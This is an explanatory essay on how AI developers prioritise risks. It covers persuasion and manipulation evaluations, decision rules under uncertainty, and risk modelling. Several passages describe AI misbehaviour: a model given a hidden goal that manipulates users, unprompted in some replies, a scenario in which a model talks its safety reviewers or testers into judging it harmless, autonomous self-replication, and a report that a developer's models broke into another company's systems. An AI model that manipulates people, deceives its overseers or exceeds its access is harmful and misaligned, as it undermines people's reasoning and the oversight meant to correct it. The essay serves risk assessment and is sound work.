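Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI announced that it intended to track persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous replication. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI (2023) graded models on this scale:

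| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What worried OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a typical person | Cheap help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
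| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation states and the extraction of secrets |

The underlying concern was that a model can produce, for almost no money, a good one-to-one conversation that would otherwise take up a skilled person's time. OpenAI would not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards, and it would stop developing one that was still rated Critical.

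The top of the scale was hard to use because a "country-wide change agent" presumably gets much of their influence from fame, timing and a large audience, which no test of a model's writing can measure. OpenAI described the scale's levels as speculative.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did "not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which ones. The company added that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contribution, it cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for labelling where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

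The old category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). OpenAI now mentions these under two of its Research Categories, "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy". Mass persuasion did not become a Research Category. Its failure to meet the criteria does not explain this, because no Research Category meets them.

### Reactions to the change

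*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected responses from outside experts. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution thought it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models were "inching up" on them. OpenAI's recent models were then rated medium, one level below the rating at which the old rule would have blocked a release. This doesn't show why OpenAI made the change, but it makes Bogen's worry reasonable.

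An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is difficult to assess before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is ambiguous because the same ability can help or harm people. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that is good at that will probably be good at propaganda too.

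Mowshowitz could accept the demotion of nuclear risks but was "definitely not okay with" the demotion of persuasion. He agreed that society should handle much of the risk at the medium level, but he thought no social response could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He wanted OpenAI to start measuring persuasion long before that point. His concern was mainly about future models. He had scored GPT-4-Turbo at 1.5 out of 4 for persuasion, the lowest of his five ratings for that model.

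### Google DeepMind's critical level

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the added harm against a world without generative AI and still calls this level exploratory. To catch less extreme risks sooner, the April 2026 version introduced lower levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

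Google DeepMind has assessed Gemini 3 Pro against the level. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective at manipulation than material produced without AI, but not significantly more effective than the company's earlier models. The model also stayed below the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

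OpenAI partly reversed course in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework estimates probability and severity and defines three capability tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but does neither for manipulation, where it describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory". The Preparedness Framework still leaves manipulation out.

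### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

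The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, and these claims were often wrong. When the researchers told that version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their persuasive effect.

Two other findings make persuasion hard to manage with a framework based on frontier releases. A tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasiveness by only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. A routine update could therefore matter more than a new generation of models. The researchers also trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same and avoid the large companies' safeguards entirely.

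A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled debaters and with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's advantage |
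|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after eight hours with a coaching tool that could show them what it would have written. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

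These results put current models well above OpenAI's old Medium level, at least in written conversation. It is harder to say whether they reach High, because the experiments compared individual conversations and did not measure influence over a country.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked to a model about a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. A developer that measured only changes in opinion could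 therefore misjudge which of its models was most dangerous.

### Separating manipulation from persuasion

These experiments all count a change of mind the same way, whether it came from a sound argument or a trick. Google DeepMind is more concerned with tricks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and food supplements.

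One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and a third read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, another AI model checked replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. The second model therefore produced some manipulation without being told to, although it also had a hidden goal.

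More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. The two AI groups often had similar outcomes, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

A single threshold for manipulation is hard to set. Counting manipulative replies measures how a model behaves, but is a poor guide to how many people it will sway. Influence can be measured by how many people change their beliefs, but that count includes people who did so for good reasons. A developer would need both measurements, probably in several countries, before it could say much about a model's manipulative ability.

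### From a changed mind to large-scale harm

A large effect in an experiment can have small consequences outside it, partly because people tend to return to their earlier views. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their expert-comparison experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the earlier UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

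The larger uncertainty is how many people would have such a conversation. The participants were paid, and those in the expert comparison typically spent 14 minutes discussing an assigned political issue, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot.

As a rough calculation, imagine an election with 30 million voters in which a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 5% of those people, or 30,000 voters, switch from the opponent to the campaign's candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the total change is 60,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the chatbot reached 20% of voters instead, the margin would change by 2 points, enough to decide many elections. That 2-point change would be only about 0.3 points if the conversations took place ten months earlier and the effect faded as it did in the experiment. All these effects would be smaller if the opponent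 had a chatbot too.

The 5% is an assumption, and people may be more attached to a party than to a view on one policy. But reach seems at least as important as persuasiveness, and a campaign would struggle to get it, whereas the companies that run popular chatbots already have it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning do not address this danger, because they restrict its customers and not the company.

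### Applying the five criteria

Persuasion seems to meet the plausibility criterion in OpenAI's own test. Both companies describe how a persuasive model could lead to serious harm, and OpenAI's 2026 document mentions election interference.

Whether persuasion can be measured well enough is more contested. Google DeepMind considers experiments with volunteers good enough to compare a model with an alert threshold, whereas OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. Persuasiveness is easier to measure than many dangerous abilities because researchers can test it on people without seriously harming them. The difficulty is estimating large-scale harm from a test score. OpenAI tracks self-improvement despite facing much the same difficulty there.

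The companies differ most clearly on severity. OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a manipulated election might not count as severe unless it led to something that did, such as a war. Google DeepMind sets no such thresholds, and it includes damage to democracy among the harms it considers.

Persuasion should also count as a net new risk. Propaganda is ancient, but AI makes it possible to hold a private conversation with each voter, full of instantly produced factual claims, at almost no cost.

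Mowshowitz thought the last criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, was the only technical reason for leaving persuasion out. He accepted its logic but objected that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to repair the damage, or convince its testers that it was harmless.

The evidence that the effects fade gives some support to OpenAI's position, because most people's opinions largely recovered without any intervention. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a fraud victim may never get the money back.

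Google DeepMind largely agrees that this kind of harm is slow and that society can defend itself. It cites the harm's "lower velocity" and the "viability of social defenses" as reasons not to require very expensive protection against model theft. It uses those facts to choose proportionate safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's criteria similar facts are a reason to exclude the harm. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm may justify a lighter response but is still worth measuring.

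### Testing before release or monitoring after it

OpenAI believes that monitoring after release is a better answer to many manipulation risks than testing models beforehand. It has a good case for influence operations, because the danger depends on who is using the model, how many fake accounts they control and whom they are trying to reach, and none of this exists before release. The ability to persuade is also closely tied to useful abilities, such as explaining a subject well. A developer that found a model very persuasive in testing could hardly remove the ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. Investigators can instead close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

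Monitoring has limits, however. A company can observe its own service but not a small open model running on someone else's computer. It may see that a customer generated thousands of political messages without learning whether anyone believed them. Monitoring also starts after release, which is too late for Mowshowitz's scenario, in which a model persuades its overseers not to act.

An experiment estimates the effect of one conversation, while monitoring gives some idea of how many such conversations are taking place. In the election example, the result depends on the product of the two. If a new version of a model doubled the effect of each conversation, a company that only counted suspicious accounts would see no change.

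The practical objection to testing is that experiments with people are slow, and companies release models often. A faster, automatic test might help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A developer could count those claims after every update and run a full experiment only if the number jumped. This would work for opinions but probably not for actions, since the petition experiments found no sign that information led people to sign.

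This modest early threshold would not have to block a release. A high score could lead to closer monitoring, limits on automated political messaging, or a new experiment with volunteers. OpenAI already studies persuasion and investigates misuse, so the main change would be deciding in advance which results require a response.

### Evidence that should change the priority

The best reason to give persuasion higher priority would be evidence that many people willingly have long political conversations with chatbots outside paid studies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public, but the size of the audience matters more than the number of attempts. A study of repeated conversations would also help, because if ten conversations over a year had a lasting effect, it would be much less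 reassuring that the effect of a single one fades.

Another warning sign would be a model persuading people to take higher-stakes actions. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy, but people may resist much harder when a model tries to get their savings or a company password. Models that could routinely overcome that resistance would be closer to OpenAI's old Critical level. A model that persuaded its own safety reviewers to approve something they should have rejected would also be closer to that level. That result would justify the power to delay a release even if no election was at risk, because every other safeguard depends on those reviewers.

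Other findings would justify a lower priority. Field trials might show that hardly anyone engages with political chatbots, or that messages from opposing sides cancel each other out. People might also learn to discount arguments they know come from AI, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far. If several trials in different countries supported a lower priority, it would be reasonable to leave persuasion to product policy.

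Developers are well placed to collect some of this evidence. They can estimate how often their users discuss politics, how long those conversations last and whether the same people return. They could also survey consenting users months later, which would provide the information about ordinary use that paid experiments lack.

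## Choosing between risks when probabilities are unknown

Developers often know roughly what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. For example, researchers can measure how far a chatbot shifts someone's opinion, but nobody can say how likely such persuasion is to decide an election. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

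### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roulette player, for example, faces risk. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction and gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies between two limits. Ignorance is worse, because people cannot even list the possible harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI involves ignorance too.

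Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal what they believe. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. This seems right, because anyone can produce a number if pressed, but some numbers have far more evidence behind them than others.

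Most people treat known and unknown probabilities differently, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 with an experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. You are given a colour to bet on, choose an urn, and win a prize if you draw a ball of that colour. Most people prefer the first urn whichever colour they are given. No single set of probabilities can explain this. Preferring the first urn for red implies believing that red has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

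If two dangers have the same best-guess probability, some people would rather eliminate the one whose odds are unknown. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. OpenAI's measurability criterion works against this preference, because a risk that nobody can measure is less likely to make the list of tracked risks.

AI developers usually face deep uncertainty. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, this exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. For example, two biologists may disagree about whether an AI model makes an epidemic more likely because they disagree about what stops amateurs from making viruses. Averaging their probability estimates would not resolve that underlying disagreement.

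### Two risks and one choice

Suppose a developer can remove only one of two risks. Risk A has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. Risk B would kill 100,000 people, and its yearly probability is between 0.001% and 1%, which is between 1 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

| Choice | Expected deaths averted if B is at its low end | Expected deaths averted if B is at its high end |
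|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 10 | 10 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1,000 |

Real forecasts can span a range nearly as wide as this thousandfold one. Before the trial with 153 novices, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

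Under the **expected value** rule, the developer multiplies each harm by its probability and removes the risk with the larger result. At the low end of B's probability range, it should remove A, which has 10 expected deaths to B's 1. The expected deaths are equal when B's probability is 0.01%, and above that the developer should remove B.

To get a single answer, it has to pick a number from the range. The geometric midpoint is a natural choice when a range covers several orders of magnitude:

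√(0.001% × 1%) ≈ 0.032%, or about 32 expected deaths a year

This favours B, but the geometric midpoint isn't an average. B's average toll is about 145 deaths a year if every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, and about 500 if every probability in the range is equally likely. All three figures favour B over A, but only some would favour B over a risk with 100 expected deaths. This dependence on which possibilities are treated as equally likely is the rule's main weakness under uncertainty. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat possibilities as equally likely just because nobody knows better.

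Under **maximin**, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 100,000 deaths from B if it removes A, but 1,000 deaths if it removes B, so it removes B.

The developer would make the same choice if B had a one-in-a-trillion chance, because maximin ignores probabilities. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many less severe but still terrible hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards.

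The minimax regret rule is to make the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If B is at its high end, removing A averts 10 expected deaths instead of 1,000, a regret of 990. If B is at its low end, removing B averts 1 instead of 10, a regret of 9. A developer following this rule therefore removes B.

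Minimax regret takes some account of what the developer gives up, which maximin does not. However, its answer depends entirely on the two ends of the range, which are usually the least reliable numbers in it. With only two options, it also gives the same answer as treating the two ends as equally likely, which is the kind of assumption it was supposed to avoid.

### Precautionary principles

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on these conditions. In an example Sunstein quotes, Gardiner compares one option that brings either $100 or a bullet with another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most of us would choose the second if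 we had no idea of the odds.

Strictly, Gardiner's principle does not apply to the two-risk example. The probabilities are unreliable and 100,000 deaths would be unacceptable, but removing B means leaving A in place, with its 10 expected deaths a year, and few people would say they care little about those. This is the principle's main weakness, since real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Sunstein objects that the principle is close to trivial when its conditions do hold, because anyone would make a tiny sacrifice to avoid a possible disaster.

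Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended a broader version, which calls for precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He argued partly that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay precautions when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. A company with a launch date is similarly tempted to delay. The broader principle favours removing B, but it does not specify how burdensome a precaution may be.

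In his 2024 essay, Sunstein offers a more usable test. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In the example, the worst case is 100 times as deadly, and avoiding it means at most 9 more expected deaths a year than the better choice would. On those figures, removing B looks sensible even though nobody knows its probability.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons people may have for focusing on the worst case. They may dislike unknown odds, or they may give extra weight to terrible outcomes even when the odds are known. Suppose researchers established that B's probability was exactly 0.01%, making the two risks equal in expected deaths. Someone who only disliked unknown odds would become indifferent between them, while someone who gave extra weight to terrible outcomes would still remove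 B.

### Robust decision making

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method for choosing a strategy without first trying to predict the future. Analysts use computers to test each strategy in many plausible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to design a better one. They want a strategy that does reasonably well across these futures, and they expect to adjust it as evidence comes in.

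An analyst applying the method to the example would find that removing A is the wrong choice if B's probability is above 0.01%, and removing B is the wrong choice if it is below. The analyst would then look for a strategy that avoids both failures. Suppose the developer can divide its effort after all, and half the effort removes 80% of a risk because the easiest measures come first. Splitting the effort equally then averts 8.8 expected deaths a year at the low end of B's range and 808 at the high end. Anywhere in the range, this is at least 80% of what the better single choice would avert. Removing only B averts 10% as many deaths as the better single choice at the low end, and removing only A averts 1% as many at the high end.

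This is probably closer to how a developer should think, since few real choices are all or nothing. But a robust strategy can avert fewer expected deaths. If B had a 90% chance of being at its low end and a 10% chance of being at its high end, removing only B would avert 100.9 expected deaths a year, while splitting the effort would avert 88.7.

The method's main weakness is that analysts have to choose which futures to test. Removing B is better in 99% of futures if they space the tested values of B's probability evenly across the range, but in only two-thirds if they space them evenly on a logarithmic scale. Counting the futures in which a strategy succeeds is therefore not a neutral way to avoid probabilities.

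### What better evidence is worth

A developer that cannot decide could try to learn more first. Keep the assumption that B has a 90% chance of being at its low end and a 10% chance of being at its high end. Without further study, the developer should remove B:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 expected deaths averted a year

If it could find out the truth before choosing, it would remove A in the first case and B in the second:

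0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 expected deaths averted a year

The value of the information is the difference, 8.1 expected deaths averted a year. That is a good return on most research budgets, but less than one might expect given how little anyone knows about B. The study helps only if it changes the developer's decision, and the developer would probably have chosen the option with fewer expected deaths anyway.

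Real studies are also imperfect. Suppose a test identifies which end of the range B is at, and is right 80% of the time. Even after a "low" result, there is still about a 2.7% chance that B is at its high end, which leaves 28 expected deaths a year. The developer should still remove B, so the test would not change the decision. The test becomes useful only if it is right more than about 92% of the time. At 95%, it would reduce expected deaths by 2.7 a year.

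Waiting for evidence can easily do more harm than the evidence prevents. If the developer removed neither risk during a year-long study, it would fail to avert 100.9 expected deaths. The evidence would avert 8.1 more expected deaths a year, so making up the loss would take more than 12 years. The developer would do better to remove B now, run the study at the same time, and switch to A if B turns out to be at the low end of its range. This works only if it can redirect its effort later.

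The evidence from the biology trial moved opinion without necessarily changing a decision. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. For a developer choosing between that outbreak and Risk A, the old and new medians (0.3% and 0.2%) are both at least 20 times the break-even point of 0.01%. The estimates also moved closer together after respondents had seen both the results and one another's forecasts. That convergence could help a group that has to reach agreement.

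### Paralysis, tiny probabilities and invented numbers

Sunstein argued in *Paralyzing Principle* that anyone who tries to be universally precautionary will find every step forbidden, "including no step at all". In frontier AI, releasing a model might help an attacker, but holding it back might delay a treatment or leave defenders without a tool for finding software flaws.

The usual reply is that only realistic threats count. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars who otherwise disagree about the precautionary principle seem to agree on this. This requirement excludes the most far-fetched catastrophes, although people will still argue about which threats are realistic. When both options carry a realistic danger, developers still have to compare the size of the dangers. Another critique, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), rejects Gardiner's attempt to capture precaution in one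 principle and points instead to a few practices from navigation. Developers may likewise do better with several modest practices than with one general rule.

Ranking risks by expected value has a similar problem, because tiny probabilities of vast harm can absorb all the effort. A one-in-100-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people is 80 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as Risk A. Anyone who invented a scenario with that probability could displace Risk A, and nobody can distinguish a one-in-100-million scenario from one a thousand times less likely.

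The economist Martin Weitzman took nearly the opposite view of extreme outcomes, arguing in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009) that the probability of a disastrous collapse was not negligible, even though nobody could know it objectively. His argument depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. If events ten times as deadly are a hundred times as rare, the largest ones add little to the expected toll. If they are only ten times as rare, each tenfold step in size adds as many expected deaths as the one before. Between 1,000 deaths and 8 billion, more than half the expected toll would then come from events that kill over a million people. Statisticians call a distribution with this slow decline fat-tailed.

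Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that under some conditions, including a fat-tailed probability distribution and strong aversion to risk, the expected loss has no upper limit and ordinary cost–benefit analysis fails. Even in less extreme cases, according to his *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the tail can matter more than the discount rate. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked the theorem against three common climate-economy models, and two did not support it.

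Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the expected deaths from an AI risk cannot literally be infinite. Even so, a developer should not drop the tail of a distribution just because it has little data there. The objection about tiny probabilities is also weaker for the risks that developers debate. Experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at tenths of a percent a year, far above one in 100 million.

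Another complaint is that invented numbers mislead. A figure such as "0.032%" looks like a measurement, and people may forget that it began as a guess. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on it.

A committee that calls one risk "significant" and another "remote" without using numbers is still guessing, but in a form that is harder to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage is much harder to refute than a prediction of a tenfold increase. A developer also often needs less precision than the critics assume. To choose between A and B, it only has to judge whether B's probability is above 0.01%.

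### Asking experts about biology

Researchers have recently tried to produce such numbers for AI, mostly by asking experts in a structured way. In Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert gave these answers for 2028:

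| Situation | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The differences between these rows may be more useful than the individual rows. An expert who is far too pessimistic about epidemics in general could still be right that safeguards remove most of the added danger. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, lowering the annual probability from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. A developer controls only part of that reduction, because it can't make DNA sellers screen their customers.

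The experts were much worse at predicting when AI would reach these abilities. Most thought it would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Experts can also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems, while another quarter gave only 30%. A developer that relies on expert forecasts to decide when to start preparing should probably start before the median date.

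### A survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no additional measures. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

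These figures are hard to take literally. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, the world would have a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, even with the safeguards. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. The definition of catastrophe also covers both a million deaths and a financial loss that a very bad year of cybercrime might approach. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

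The confidence interval shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed or how accurate they were. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. Concentration of power and false information ranked among the five most severe risks, and neither is a Tracked Category at OpenAI.

### Building a probabilistic model

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Murray and colleagues adapted this approach for AI at SaferAI, a research organisation. For a cyberattack, the basic calculation is:

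Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the one before. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for every factor. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of total damage instead of one number.

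*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It links each factor to AI scores on two tests of hacking skill, so that a new score would update the estimated damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage.

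Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. In the scenario with both sets of estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so three factors that are each 70% too low would make the total about 37 times too low (0.3³ ≈ 0.027). Some of the humans' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

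The apparent fall in risk in the other two models may be partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which left out some of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The work is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts differ tenfold on total damage, the model can show whether they disagree about how many criminals will try or how often they will succeed.

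*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands for likelihood and severity instead of more precise figures, and combines the estimates in a "report card". These bands seem to fit the evidence better, although one risk may still be several times as likely or severe as another in the same band.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from nuclear power transfer poorly to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. There is no consensus on the best method, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the SaferAI method works for diffuse harms such as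 disruption of the labour market, so a developer that tracked only what it could model this way would leave those harms out.

### When a developer can reasonably set a risk aside

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists making deployment decisions under high uncertainty as an unsolved problem. Developers cannot wait for a solution, but they can ask practical questions that do not require a precise probability.

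**Is there a cheap safeguard?** A developer can calculate how likely a harm must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard against Risk B costs $10 million a year and halves the risk, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. The safeguard has to prevent at least one expected death a year, which it does if B's probability is at least 0.002%. Almost all of B's range of 0.001% to 1% is above that threshold, so the developer should adopt the safeguard without waiting for a better estimate. A risk that doesn't justify blocking a release may still justify a filter or a monitoring system.

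A wrong choice does more harm when the developer cannot reverse it. If the developer removes A while B is at its high end, the mistake leads to 990 additional expected deaths a year. Reviewing and reversing the decision after one year would limit the total to about that number, but a decision that nobody can undo for ten years could lead to 9,900. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A developer should therefore be much slower to set a risk aside before releasing a model's weights than before launching a service it can switch off.

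A developer can wait to prepare for a risk if it will get enough warning to build the safeguards in time. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the warning signs are likely to appear three months before the danger, the developer has to start nine months before the signs appear. The virology forecasts suggest that such warnings may come late or not at all, and Astra's strong cyber results arrived before OpenAI had finished working out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

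If no plausible result of further study would change the decision, the developer should stop studying the risk and act on the information it has. If a result could change the decision, and the study would be a small expense compared with the harm, setting the risk aside without doing the study is hard to defend. The developer should also write down beforehand which result would change its decision, because almost any finding can seem to support the existing policy afterwards.

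Two of OpenAI's Research Categories look the same under its five criteria but differ on these questions. Nuclear weapons are a fairly good candidate for lower priority because the physical barriers to building one should leave more time to respond, and secrecy limits how much OpenAI could learn by studying the risk further itself. In the meantime, it can keep training its models to refuse dangerous requests.

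Autonomous replication is a poor candidate for postponement, because a model that had copied itself to computers around the world could be very hard to remove, and there might be little warning. Tests such as RepliBench already exist, so studying the risk further takes fairly little work. Even a developer that thought the danger unlikely would have good reason to run those tests on every major model and decide in advance what score would make it stop.

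## Keeping track of a risk that has been set aside

A developer may have good reasons for giving a risk low priority, but those reasons can stop being true as models improve, and someone has to notice when they do. In late May 2026, some of OpenAI's staff saw early signs of a danger that the company had classed as a research topic. About six weeks later, its models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took another week to discover the break-in.

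### Writing the decision down

A risk register is a maintained list that gives each risk's owner, the evidence, the current decision and a review date. For a deprioritised risk, the entry should also record why the developer set it aside, what to watch, and what would reopen the decision.

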